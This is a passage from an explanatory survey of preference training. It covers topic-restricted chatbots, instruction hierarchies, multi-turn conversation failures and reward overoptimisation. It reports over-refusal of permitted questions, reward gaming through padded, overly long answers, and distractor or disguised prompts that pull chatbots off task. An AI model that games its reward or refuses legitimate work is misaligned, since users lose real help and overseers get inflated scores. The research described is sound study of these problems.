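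Generated rubrics can also mislead the judge that uses them. In *Beyond Rubrics*, Yue, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested a judge with 8 billion parameters on RewardBench 2. It was right 57.04% of the time without a rubric and 50.63% when it first wrote one for each prompt. In a sample of the mistakes, the most common problems were missing criteria (34.2%) and criteria that were too rigid or did not fit (24.1%). Yue and colleagues attribute many of these failures to writing the rubric before seeing the answers, since the prompt alone may not be enough to predict what will distinguish them.

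However, the same judge's score on Focus, the part of the test that measures relevance, rose from 74.35% to between 76.7% and 77.7% when three other models wrote the rubrics. Its safety score fell from 69.62% to between 41% and 53%. A rubric may help a judge assess relevance but make it worse at assessing other qualities.

Yue and colleagues got better results by replacing the rubrics with one reusable guide for each subject area. A language model developed each guide from 100 examples, and the guides explained both what to look for in answers and how to compare them. With these guides, the judge scored 70.48% overall and 80.51% on Focus. The experiments tested how well the judge evaluates answers, but not whether a policy trained on its judgements stays on topic.

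## Can training keep a chatbot to the subject its operator has set?

The operator's limit on subjects is in the system prompt, so a checklist written only from the user's question leaves it out. Training with such a checklist cannot teach a garden centre's chatbot to stay away from tax returns.

*CantTalkAboutThis* (Sreedhar, Rebedea and colleagues, 2024) gives a harder example. A chatbot that only books flights has just confirmed a trip to Miami, and the user asks about the best beaches nearby. The question follows naturally from the conversation, and a list of beaches would be useful, but recommending beaches is outside the chatbot's task. A request for a book recommendation would have been much easier to recognize as a change of subject.

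A general preference for helpfulness can work against keeping a chatbot on topic. In the study by Hosking and colleagues, refusing a reasonable request lowered people's ratings more than any other fault. Suppose a reward model trained on such ratings gives the list of beaches 2 points and a polite refusal 0. With β = 1, the exact solution for RLHF multiplies the odds of the list relative to the refusal by e², or about 7. The reward model will probably learn to favour the refusal only if some of its training pairs include a system prompt that makes declining the better answer.

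### Training on planted distractors

Sreedhar and colleagues at the chipmaker NVIDIA built a dataset to teach models to deflect distractors, which are user messages meant to draw a chatbot away from its subject. They had language models write nearly all of it, in five steps.

1. GPT-4 Turbo proposed 60 scenarios in each of nine fields, including health, banking, travel and taxes.
2. For each scenario it wrote a detailed system prompt, covering what the chatbot may discuss, how the conversation should proceed and what to do in unusual cases.
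3. A model wrote two conversations per scenario, 1,080 in all, in which both sides kept to the subject. They averaged about 20 messages.
4. The model then wrote five distractors for each conversation and chose a chatbot message for each one to follow. After "Your flight has been booked", for example, the user asks how to get a pilot's licence.
5. The researchers inserted the distractors at those points, each with a stock reply in which the chatbot apologises and says it can only answer questions related to the scenario.

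The researchers made one version of the conversations and distractors with GPT-4 Turbo and another with Mixtral, an open model. They then trained models on the chatbot's side of these conversations by supervised fine-tuning, without preference pairs or rewards.

For the main test, the researchers kept the banking conversations out of training. They also asked two experts in dialogue systems to write new distractors for 20 of these conversations, five for each.

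| Model | Human-written distractors deflected | On-topic turns answered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 52.5% | 99.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 38.3% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 16.1% | 100% |
| NVIDIA's aligned 43B model | 10.1% | 99.1% |
| Mixtral-Instruct | 5.0% | 100% |
| 43B model fine-tuned on the GPT-4 version | 74.7% | 99.5% |
| 43B model fine-tuned on the Mixtral version | 94.9% | 96.7% |
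| Llama 3 8B fine-tuned on the Mixtral version | 81.0% | 99.5% |

NVIDIA had already aligned its 43-billion-parameter model on general-purpose data, which evidently did little to help it deflect distractors. After fine-tuning on a few thousand examples, the much smaller Llama model did better than GPT-4 Turbo and still answered nearly all the on-topic questions.

The table also shows a trade-off between the fine-tuned models. Suppose 110 of 1,000 user messages are distractors, about the share in the dataset. The fine-tuned 8B model would answer about 21 of them and wrongly refuse about 4 legitimate questions. The 43B model trained on the Mixtral version would answer 6 distractors but refuse about 29 legitimate questions. An operator who mainly wants to serve customers might prefer the 8B model.

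These results come from a small test in a single field. With about 100 distractors, chance could shift the 81% by about 8 percentage points in either direction. The scoring may also have favoured the fine-tuned models. A program counted a distractor as deflected if the reply contained a phrase such as "I am sorry" or "related to the scenario", which those models had learned word for word. The instructions told every model to use a set refusal, but a model that steered the user back in its own words could still have counted as failing. The scoring probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since GPT-4 Turbo deflected 74% of the distractors that GPT-4 had written.

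Every model did worse on the human-written distractors than on the machine-written ones. Two thirds of the machine-written distractors broke the rule about which topics the chatbot may discuss, compared with a third of the human-written ones. The rest of the human-written distractors mostly broke rules about forbidden topics, tone or the order of the conversation. The human-written distractors were also closer in meaning to the message before them.

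Some distractors were close enough to the topic that the right response is debatable. In a conversation about closing a bank account, the machine-written distractor was a question about trends in digital payments. The human-written one was about how many pending transactions the user had, which a bank might well want its chatbot to answer. If the system prompt doesn't cover such questions, answering them isn't clearly a mistake.

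The training did little harm to other abilities. When Sreedhar and colleagues added the dataset to the general training of a different model, its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation with follow-up questions, rose from 7.26 to 7.42 out of 10. Scores improved most in reasoning and mathematics but fell in writing and in extracting information from texts. The researchers also tried replacing the stock apology with replies that acknowledge the question and lead back to the task, which users would presumably find less abrupt.

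### Preferences and rewards that favour the operator

Preference training can teach a related skill. Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024), in *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback*, trained a model to avoid a subject named in its instructions and discuss another one instead. A garden centre might use this to keep its chatbot from talking about a rival shop.

"Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback" describes a way to produce preference pairs without asking anyone to rank answers. A model critiques and revises an answer that mentions the forbidden subject, and direct preference optimization (DPO) then trains the chatbot to favour the revision. The two answers presumably have much the same tone and length, so the pair shows more clearly than an ordinary one that the subject is what should change. The resulting 13-billion-parameter model avoided the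 forbidden subject significantly better than the RLHF-trained Llama-2-13B-Chat, and about as well as GPT-4.

It is easier to define what counts as avoiding one named subject than what counts as keeping to one. A model told not to mention a rival shop can check its answer for any mention of that shop, but an instruction to discuss only plants rules out countless other subjects.

A more general approach is to train models to rank instructions by who gave them. *IH-Challenge* (2026) traces this idea, the instruction hierarchy, to a 2024 paper by Wallace and colleagues. If the system prompt forbids revealing a PIN and the user asks for it, the model should follow the system prompt. Several later projects turn this ranking into a training signal:

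- *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) uses reinforcement learning on pairs of system prompts and user requests. Claude Sonnet 4 rewrote half of the requests so that part of each one conflicted with the system prompt. To earn the reward, the policy has to reject that part and still help with the rest. If a customer asked the garden centre's chatbot about both a cactus and a tax return, it should answer only the question about the cactus.
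- *IH-Challenge* uses simple tasks that a program can grade. During training, a second model repeatedly probes the policy to find a message that makes it break its instructions, and the policy then trains on that message.
- *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) applies a form of DPO to five levels of authority. From highest to lowest, these are the platform's rules, the developer's system prompt, settings for the individual user, the user's message, and data or tool outputs. Five levels give ten possible pairs, and the model has to learn which side wins in each.

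*HIPO* (2026) keeps the interests of the operator and the user apart in the reward itself. One reward measures compliance with the system prompt and another measures usefulness to the user. Training then looks for the most useful policy whose compliance stays above a set level. The standard way to solve such a problem is to maximise

usefulness + λ × (compliance − required level)

and to raise the number λ for as long as compliance is too low. Suppose tax advice scores 1 for usefulness and 0 for compliance, while a polite refusal scores 0.2 and 1. At λ = 0.5 the tax advice has the higher total, by 0.3 points. Once λ passes 0.8, the refusal wins. With a fixed weight, a developer would have to guess this value in advance.

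The constraint applies to average compliance, though, so a policy can meet it and still answer some off-topic questions. The constraint also depends on the AI judge that measures compliance. If the judge rated a list of Miami beaches as compliant, raising λ would not discourage that answer.

It is unclear how reliable such training has made models. According to *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026), evaluations published in 2024 and 2025 found that proprietary models could still give a user's request more weight than the system prompt.

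### When the limit is only implied

Ranking instructions helps only if the model detects that two of them conflict. A request for a PIN plainly conflicts with an order to keep it secret. But if a system prompt only describes the chatbot as a garden centre's assistant, answering a tax question breaks no explicit rule. A model that interprets the prompt and the question literally could treat them as compatible and answer.

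The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document describing how its models should behave, gives the example of a recipe app whose instructions mention only recipes and culinary advice (OpenAI, 2025). When a user asks for the latest sports news, the model should reply that its expertise is in cooking and offer help with that. OpenAI explains that the request violates the spirit of the developer's instructions. The sample reply doesn't say that the model won't provide the news, so a user might have to work that out.

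In this document, OpenAI ranks developer instructions above user requests but below its own rules. It gives developers wide latitude because it expects those who restrict their users too much to lose out to competitors. That argument is weaker where users can't easily switch, as with a chatbot run by their bank or employer.

OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that developers still direct their applications within OpenAI's limits, and that users direct the model within the limits set by OpenAI and the developer. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* compares the versions in detail. It describes the order of authority as fundamentally unchanged and notes a longer discussion of following both the letter and the spirit of instructions.

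Under the new version, a model should therefore infer from a narrow system prompt what the operator wanted. A recipe chatbot should presumably still decline to report sports news. But it should answer a question about which wine suits a dish, even if the prompt never mentions wine, unless the operator evidently wanted to exclude it. This boundary is more sensible but harder to specify in a reward.

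OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026), the company tested several models on 596 short conversations covering all the text-based parts of an earlier version. In one conversation, a user asks for three haiku from a chatbot that may only ever reply with a single haiku. An AI grader judged 72% of GPT-4o's replies compliant, 89% of GPT-5 Thinking's and 87% of the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking's. These rates cover everything from honesty to style, so they don't show how often a model left its permitted subject. The test also used everyday conversations in which users weren't trying to trick the model.

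### How newer models handle off-topic requests

The most direct test is *OffTopicEval*, a benchmark by Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025). The researchers wrote system prompts for 21 chatbots, such as assistants for banking, human resources and medical appointments. Each prompt spelled out what the chatbot could and could not do, gave it a reply to use for questions outside its scope, and included examples.

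Each chatbot received 50 permitted questions in English and 3,351 factual exam questions from unrelated subjects. It also received versions of the exam questions that another model had rewritten to look like part of the chatbot's job. A good chatbot would answer all the permitted questions and refuse all the others.

| Model | Permitted questions answered | Plain off-topic questions refused | Disguised off-topic questions refused |
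|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.8% | 97.6% | 92.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% |
| Qwen-3 235B | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
| Mistral 24B | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |

The best models of 2025 were good at keeping to a set subject. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro refused at least 95% of both kinds of off-topic question while answering a similar share of the permitted ones. The tested models are now more than a year old, and current ones may well do better.

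Most of the other models either refused too many permitted questions or answered too many off-topic ones. Lei and colleagues combine the acceptance rate for permitted questions and the average refusal rate for off-topic ones into a single score, their harmonic mean. GPT-4o mini scores 77 and Claude 3.5 Haiku 60. But if 950 of 1,000 messages were permitted questions and 50 were plain off-topic ones, GPT-4o mini would refuse about 335 permitted questions and answer one off-topic question, while Claude 3.5 Haiku would refuse one permitted question and answer about 46 off-topic ones. A garden centre would surely choose Haiku. A bank that could be held to whatever its chatbot says about investments might care more about the 46 off-topic answers.

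Refusing a permitted question is a form of over-refusal, like declining a harmless request on safety grounds, except that the cause is the operator's limit on subjects.

Neither set of questions includes many borderline cases. The off-topic questions come from school and professional exams, and the researchers kept an on-topic question only if three annotators all agreed it was in scope. A model could therefore do very well on this benchmark and still answer borderline off-topic questions, such as a request for beaches near Miami.

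Reasoning before answering had no consistent effect on refusals. Switching it on lowered Qwen-3 32B's refusal rate for plain off-topic questions from 97% to 38%, but raised Qwen-3 30B's from 82% to nearly 100%. Llama 3.3 70B, acting as a human resources assistant, refused nearly 100% of plain off-topic questions at first, but only 53% after it had answered one disguised question. This suggests that answering one off-topic question can make a model less likely to refuse others later in the conversation.

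Lei and colleagues also tried a fix that needs no training. They followed the user's message with an instruction to forget the text above and focus on the system prompt. Llama 3.3 70B then refused 85% of disguised questions instead of 4%, and still answered 98% of permitted ones. The model could evidently recognise most of the disguised questions as off topic, but did not refuse them without the reminder.

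The same reminder made other models far too strict. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite went from refusing 37% of disguised questions to refusing 94%, but the share of permitted questions it answered fell from 97% to 57%. In Hindi, Mistral 24B answered only 19% of permitted questions with the reminder. A gentler alternative was to have the model restate the user's question in its simplest form before responding. This raised GPT-5's refusal rate for disguised questions from 63% to 75%, and the model still answered almost as many permitted questions as before.

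### Filters around the model

An operator can also leave the chatbot as it is and put a separate filter around it. The filter reads each message before the chatbot does and, if the message is off topic, blocks it or sends a standard reply. A second filter can check the chatbot's answer before the user sees it. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails is a toolkit for building such controls, with rules written in a special-purpose language. Sreedhar and colleagues wanted to let operators state their rules in ordinary language instead.

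Filters work with any model, and an operator can change the permitted subject without retraining anything. However, a filter that reads only the latest message will misjudge "And in January?", which is on topic if the user has just asked about watering a cactus. To judge such messages, the filter has to read the conversation and the system prompt, as the chatbot does.

Filters involve the same trade-off between letting too much through and blocking too much. Sreedhar and colleagues used their fine-tuned 43B model as a filter for toxic messages and compared it with Llama Guard, which Meta built for that purpose. Their model caught 76% of the toxic messages, but only 42% of the messages it flagged were toxic. Llama Guard caught 47%, and 68% of the messages it flagged were toxic. Sreedhar and colleagues did not run a topic filter on their distractors, so the results don't show whether a filter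 would keep a chatbot on its subject better than fine-tuning does.

An operator can use both a filter and a fine-tuned model. Suppose the filter catches 80% of distractors and wrongly blocks 2% of legitimate questions, and the fine-tuned 8B model handles whatever the filter lets through. If their mistakes were independent, the chatbot would answer only about 4% of distractors, compared with 19% without the filter, while wrongful refusals would rise from 0.5% to about 2.5%. But their mistakes probably overlap. A question about Miami beaches, for example, is hard for the filter and the model to classify for the same reason, so the filter would help least with the distractors that the chatbot already misses.

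## Why do models lose the thread of a long conversation?

A chatbot can stay on the topic its operator set and still ignore what the user said three messages ago. This is probably because developers mostly collect preferences about one reply at a time. The rater reads the conversation so far and picks the better of two next replies, without seeing how the conversation would continue after either one.

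### A good reply or a good result

Suppose a user asks in January how often to water a cactus, but doesn't mention that the room is unheated. In a room that cold, the plant needs hardly any water until spring. One model gives an interval straight away, and the user then asks how much water to use and whether to add fertiliser. Another model asks about the heating first.

The table shows the score a rater might give each reply if they saw only the conversation up to that point. The outcome is worth 3 points if the advice suits the room, minus half a point if the user had to answer a question.

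| | Direct answer | Clarifying question |
|---|---|---|
| First reply | Water every two weeks: 2 | Asks whether the room is heated: 0.5 |
| Second reply | Use a small cup of water: 2 | Hardly any water until spring: 2 |
| Third reply | Fertilise once a month: 2 | No fertiliser until spring: 2 |
| Sum of reply scores | 6 | 4.5 |
| Score for the outcome | 0 | 2.5 |

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a rater would choose the direct answer 82% of the time when comparing the first replies, but would choose the conversation with the question 92% of the time when comparing the finished conversations. Adding up the reply scores doesn't solve the problem, because the later replies in the first conversation look sensible to anyone who doesn't know about the cold room.

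In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024) argue that a rater can hardly judge a clarifying question without seeing the user's response and how the chatbot uses it. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspect that raters therefore favour complete answers that assume one reading of an ambiguous request.

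*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) describes such a case. A simulated user wanted a function that splits a text file into words. One reply supplied code that also removed punctuation and common words, which the user hadn't requested. The other asked about the user's preferences. An AI judge of helpfulness rated the first reply higher, although its code was wrong. The second reply scored clearly higher when the next two or three exchanges were taken into account.

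### One instruction in several messages

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) measured what happens when a user gives a request in pieces. In one maths problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then adds the other facts one message at a time.

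The researchers split about 600 instructions in this way. GPT-4o drafted the pieces, and people checked them. The instructions covered six tasks: Python functions, database queries, commands to other software, elementary maths, captions for tables and summaries of about twenty documents. GPT-4o-mini played the user and chose which piece to reveal next. Fifteen models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, attempted each instruction ten times in each format.

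Scores were 39% lower on average when models received the instruction in pieces over several messages. Rewording the instruction into pieces explains little of this drop, since models kept 95% of their original performance when they received all the pieces in one message. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 97.3 to 43.8 on database queries, but only from 54.8 to 46.2 on captions. Across all tasks it kept 64.5% of its performance, only slightly more than the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B, which kept 62.5%.

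Laban and colleagues used the repeated attempts to separate lost ability from unreliability. They measured ability by the 90th percentile of a model's scores on an instruction, which is close to its best attempt. Ability fell by 16%. They measured unreliability by the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles, which grew by 112%. The two percentages have different baselines, so they don't add up to the 39%, but they suggest that the models could often still do the task but frequently failed to. With split instructions, good and bad attempts at the same task were about 50 points apart.

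The 2026 conference version of the paper reports a 15% loss of ability. It also explains that a model in a split conversation got credit for its best answer at any point, while a model that received everything at once had a single try. This scoring favoured the split format, so the real loss may be larger.

The models often answered before they had enough information and filled the gaps with assumptions. They then built later replies on these early answers, and they used messages in the middle of the conversation less than the first and last ones. Longer replies tended to contain more assumptions. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, wrote replies about a third longer than the other models did, and their performance dropped by about as much as the others'.

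Training on ratings of single replies could well encourage early, complete-looking answers. But Laban and colleagues compared finished models, so their results don't show whether RLHF or an earlier stage of training is responsible.

Reminders helped somewhat. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o averaged 93.0 with the original instructions and 59.1 with split ones. Its score rose to 65.3 when the user repeated all earlier details in every message, and to 76.6 when the user restated everything at the end. Making the model's choice of words less random did little to improve reliability in split conversations. Translating a document a few sentences at a time caused no clear loss, presumably because new sentences don't change how the earlier ones should read.

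### Have newer models improved?

Laban's team repeated the test with models from GPT-5 onward. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the drop in accuracy shrank from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks.

*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. The size of the drop depended on both the task and the model, and a better score on complete instructions did not mean a smaller drop. To measure how much a model's own earlier replies contributed to the drop, the researchers replayed 2,973 conversations, replacing every reply except the last with "Acknowledged" and having the model generate the last one again. Scores rose by an average of 2.7 points out of 100. Earlier replies evidently do some harm, but on average far too little to explain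 losses as large as those in the original study.

The harm may be concentrated in particular replies. Researchers took 237 conversations that had gone badly and replaced one earlier reply at a time. In 64% of the conversations, at least one of these replacements improved the result. Some of these conversations might have gone better on a second attempt anyway, since the researchers had selected them for their poor results.

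Other studies found performance drops in different settings. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026), simulated users changed their minds partway through, and accuracy fell by up to about 30%. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) reports that over eight rounds of changes to a program, previously correct behaviour broke in 40% to 73% of tasks, depending on the model. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) used real patients' questions, and GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the next. That drop is harder to interpret, because follow-up questions may be more difficult.

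These losses are not inevitable, though. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation* (2026) tested systems that look up documents before answering, and at least one model kept nearly all of its single-message performance. The self-training method in *Found in Conversation* (2026) closed 75% to 100% of the gap on maths problems split across messages, although the smallest model became somewhat worse at answering complete questions.

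### Keeping the first instruction in force

Meta dealt with a narrower version of the problem in 2023. According to *Llama 2* (2023), early RLHF versions of its chat model stopped following instructions such as "Act as Napoleon" after a few turns. The developers responded with a method they called Ghost Attention. They attached the instruction to every user message in a conversation and had the latest RLHF model write replies. Then they deleted the instruction from all but the first message and fine-tuned the model on the result, using this loss:

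loss = −log P(last reply | conversation with the instruction only at the start)

This taught the model to reply as if the user had just repeated the instruction. It kept following the instruction for more than 20 turns, until the conversation reached the maximum length it could process. It also kept answering in haiku when told to, although that instruction was not in the training data.

This method is supervised fine-tuning, with no reward for how the conversation turns out. It helps a model follow a rule that the user states at the beginning, but it doesn't teach the model to ask about the unheated room or to revise its advice after hearing about it. Meta's human evaluation had a similar gap because raters judged only the final reply in each conversation.

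### Rewarding the whole conversation

Lang and colleagues had an AI judge compare complete conversations. In their main test, a teacher model explains a topic to a simulated student with no information about how that student prefers to learn. One version of their method keeps the usual RLHF objective, including the KL penalty, but trains the reward model on these comparisons and uses it to score the finished conversation instead of a single reply.

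Another version, multi-turn preference optimization (MTPO), needs no such reward. It trains a policy by having it compete against itself, again with a KL penalty, to find a policy that no other would beat in direct comparisons.

With a teacher model with 3 billion parameters, the whole-conversation reward beat RLHF on single replies in 82% of comparisons, and the best form of MTPO did so in 95%. With a teacher about a quarter of that size, the figures were only 55% and 72%. Gemini Ultra both supplied the training preferences and judged the comparisons, so the training succeeded by Gemini Ultra's standard, but nobody tested whether human students would learn more.

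*Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) addresses another mismatch between training and use. Developers often train a policy to write the last reply in stored conversations, where another model wrote the earlier replies. In use, the policy has to continue from its own earlier replies, including any mistakes.

Their method, REFUEL, has the current policy talk to a simulated user. At a randomly chosen turn, the policy writes two different replies, A and B, and continues each conversation to the end. A reward model scores both conversations, and training minimises:

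(β × [log ratio of A − log ratio of B] − [reward of conversation A − reward of conversation B])²

Here "ratio" is a reply's new probability divided by its current one. In the cactus example, the conversation with the clarifying question earns 2.5 points more than the one with the direct answer. With β = 1, REFUEL's target would be to multiply the odds of the question, relative to the direct answer, by about 12.

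Gao and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B in three ways, all using the same kind of update, and had GPT-4 compare the resulting models with the original. The table gives their win rates at three points in the conversation.

| Model | First turn | Third turn | Fifth turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the last reply of stored conversations | 51.6% | 45.4% | 42.2% |
| Trained on the last reply of its own conversations | 55.2% | 54.2% | 57.8% |
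| REFUEL, trained on replies at any turn | 55.2% | 58.8% | 58.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, for comparison | 70.4% | 61.0% | 55.4% |

The model trained on stored conversations got worse as the conversation went on, while the model trained with REFUEL eventually outperformed one almost nine times its size. Most of the improvement by the fifth turn came from training the model on its own conversations, and rewarding earlier replies for their later effects added less than a point. Each rate is based on 500 conversations, so chance alone could shift it by about 4 points.

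### Estimating where a reply will lead

CollabLLM gives each reply a reward of its own, based on its likely consequences. After the model writes a reply, a simulated user continues the conversation for a few turns, several times over. The reply's reward is the average, over these continuations, of:

task success − length penalty + interactivity

The length penalty grows with the number of tokens in the conversation, up to a maximum of 1. An AI judge scores interactivity between 0 and 1. Wu and colleagues then train the model with PPO or DPO on these rewards. A clarifying question that would receive little reward by itself can now be rewarded partly for the answer it makes possible.

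They compared their models, based on Llama 3.1 8B, with Llama 3.1 8B prompted to ask questions. The version trained with DPO on fresh conversations solved 16.5% of difficult maths problems, against 12.5% for the prompted model, and 13.0% of coding problems, against 11.0%. Interactivity improved much more, but the models were also rewarded for it.

Wu and colleagues also tested the method with 201 people, who each wrote a document with the help of one of three assistants. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with CollabLLM than with the original model, and participants finished 10.4% faster. Some participants complained that CollabLLM asked for information they had already given.

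### What simulated users can show

Apart from that study and the patients' questions, most of this evidence comes from conversations in which a language model plays the user. Researchers can repeat these conversations many times and change one detail, which would be impractical with people. Laban and colleagues inspected several hundred of their conversations and found simulation errors in fewer than 5%.

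Laban and colleagues present their simulation as a test of models, not a description of how people behave. The simulated user has a complete request from the start and reveals all of it if the conversation goes on long enough. Real users misunderstand, change their minds or give up, so the researchers expect greater losses in practice. Losses might be smaller in some conversations, because a person can object as soon as a reply goes wrong.

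Training on simulated users also risks teaching the policy what works with the simulator but not with people. Zhang and colleagues guarded against this by training with one simulator and evaluating with another. Neither simulator can show how many questions a real person would put up with.

### When is a question worth the delay?

Asking first scores higher on average only if users' needs differ enough. In the cactus example, the direct answer scores 3 points in a heated room and 0 in an unheated one, while asking first scores 2.5 in both. Asking therefore scores higher on average if more than one user in six has an unheated room.

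Zhang and colleagues build a similar comparison into their preference labels. Several simulated users, each with a different reading of an ambiguous question, respond to the model's clarifying question. The label depends on how many of them get the answer they expected, and a tie goes to the direct answer. Compared with models trained on ordinary preferences, models trained on these labels scored 4% to 5% higher on a measure of how well their answers covered the different readings, and were 3% more accurate at deciding when to ask. But speed matters only in a tie, so the label favors a clarifying question that helps one more user even if all the others gain nothing from answering it.

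CollabLLM also asks for clarification when it doesn't need to. On a test with both ambiguous and clear questions, it asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, compared with 16% for the original model. But it answered only 72% of the clear ones directly, compared with 90%. If asking unnecessarily is as bad as failing to ask when needed, CollabLLM does better than the original model only when more than about a third of the questions are ambiguous.

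## What happens when a model is trained too hard to please?

CollabLLM's unnecessary questions are a mild case of overoptimisation, which can happen when a model is trained too hard on any reward. The score keeps rising while real quality falls. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

### Better at first, then worse

To observe overoptimisation, researchers need to know the real quality of answers throughout training, and asking people each time is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT project in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of them to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion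 parameters. They then optimised a policy against a smaller reward model and tracked the gold score.

They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n selection, the policy doesn't change. It writes n answers, and a program keeps the one that the small reward model scores highest. The other way was PPO, mostly without a KL penalty. In both cases the gold score rose and then fell, following these curves:

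best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. During reinforcement learning, d grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, so it can be used as a measure of training length. The number α describes how fast quality improves at first, and β describes how strongly the reward model's errors reduce it. Both numbers differ between the two methods.

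Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n. The gold score peaks at 1 when d = 2, which takes about 150 answers per prompt, and falls back to zero when d = 4, which would take about 24 million. For reinforcement learning with α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gold score peaks at 1.36 when d is about 2.7 and returns to zero when d is about 7.4.

Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trial and error. However, after they chose the best-of-n formula from results with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

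### Why there is a peak

Random errors in the reward model can't explain the peak, because under the usual assumptions about such errors, a higher score still means a better answer on average. For example, if the errors vary as much as real quality does, an answer scored two points above the mean is, on average, only one point above it in real quality.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. If the answers about cacti in that data ranged from one sentence to one paragraph, and longer ones were always better, the reward model may learn that longer is better without limit. The policy then writes three pages, a length at which the rule no longer holds. The researchers had seen optimised policies write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

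Overoptimization did less harm with larger reward models. In reinforcement learning, α stayed about the same as the reward model grew, while β fell. In the example, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 would move the peak from d = 2.7 to d = 4.5 and raise it from 1.36 to 1.79. More preference data helped too, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly learned anything. A larger policy gained less from the training than a smaller one, but its quality peaked at almost the same distance from the starting model.

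The experiment does not account for errors in the gold model. If that model gives higher scores to padded or flattering answers, a policy that learns to pad or flatter counts as improved. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that real raters can also choose answers that only appear to do what they want.

### What later work has changed

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for the reinforcement learning curve also fits DPO and similar methods, which have no separate reward model. The paper uses GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score.

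Gao and colleagues had found no clear rule for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. The best achievable improvement grows roughly as

√(the smaller of log M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. With little data, moving further from the reference model therefore brings no benefit and risks overoptimisation. More data helps slowly, since √(log M) grows by only about 40% when M rises from 600 to 300,000.

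Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on data with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the best gold score, and about 95% when a third of the labels were reversed at random. But they only selected or reweighted answers from a fixed policy, and have not yet tested the formula with human preferences or by training a policy.

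Quality does not always decline as training continues. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which quality can also rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. The outcome depends on which answers the reward model gets wrong. A reward model that gives ten extra points only to padded answers does a great deal of harm, while giving them to every answer does none.

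### Length as a shortcut

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the gain from RLHF came from longer answers. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three kinds of data: general questions with human labels (WebGPT), technical questions with upvotes as labels (Stack), and conversations with machine-made preferences (RLCD). Answers to the general questions grew from 100 to 230 tokens.

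The researchers then sorted answers into groups of similar length and compared rewards before and after training within each group. On WebGPT, only 2% of the gain in reward remained. The share was 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack, perhaps because Stack answers were already close to the maximum length and couldn't grow much.

In one experiment, researchers replaced the reward model with a formula that scored answers only by how close they came to a target length. Simulated judges preferred the resulting policy to the original model 56% of the time on WebGPT, compared with 58% for ordinary PPO. On the other two datasets, the formula did slightly better than the learned reward.

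Length alone does not explain the judges' preferences. When the researchers took the longest of eight answers from the original model, the win rate on WebGPT was only 48%, although these answers were longer than those of the policy trained on the formula. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty kept the policy from repeating itself, so it had to become more descriptive to make its answers longer.

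The preference data were only slightly biased towards length, with the longer answer winning in 56% to 63% of pairs. Yet the correlation between length and reward was between 0.55 and 0.72. The reward models learned little from most pairs, and the pairs they predicted confidently were mainly those in which the longer answer had won. A few easy examples may therefore have made the models much more biased towards length than the data were.

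A longer answer can be more useful, but when Kim and Seo trained a policy on length alone, a smaller share of its sentences was relevant, so some of the extra text was padding.

### Full marks for irrelevant words

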